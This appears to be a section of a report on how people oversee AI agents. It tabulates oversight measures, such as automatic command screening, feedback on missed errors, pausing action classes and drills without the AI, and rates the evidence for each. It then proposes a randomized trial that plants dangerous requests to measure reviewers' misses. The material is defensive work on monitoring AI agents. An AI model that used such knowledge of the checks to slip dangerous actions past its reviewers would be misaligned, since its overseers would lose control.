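### Tested and borrowed measures

Few of these measures have evidence from people who oversee AI. The rest come from other work or from reasoning about costs:

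| Measure | Main evidence | Status for overseers of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening of commands | Anthropic's study with planted commands | Tested, by the company that makes the screen |
| Prompt feedback on missed errors | Python tasks set by Dissanayake and colleagues | Tested on 36 people, with no group that went without feedback |
| Fewer requests per reviewer | Turan's simulation, and the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers | Partly tested |
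| Pausing a whole class of actions | The stopping rule | Reasoning only |
| Crisis checklist | Simulated surgery | Borrowed |
| Less guidance for experts | Classroom studies | Borrowed |
| Written conditions for departures | Butler and colleagues, with discouraging results | Borrowed |
| Three questions before acting | Cohen-Hatton and Honey, 80 fire commanders | Borrowed |
| Unpredictable exercises | Landman's 20 pilots | Borrowed |
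| Premortem | Army planning exercises | Borrowed |
| Drills without the AI | Experience with other automation | Borrowed |

A company could test several of the borrowed measures on its own staff. It might give the three questions to engineers on a randomly chosen half of its shifts and plant the same mix of dangerous and harmless requests in every shift. After a few months, it could compare misses and false alarms between the two groups. Five engineers are too few to show much, but a company with several hundred would get better evidence about overseeing agents than it can get from the fire service.
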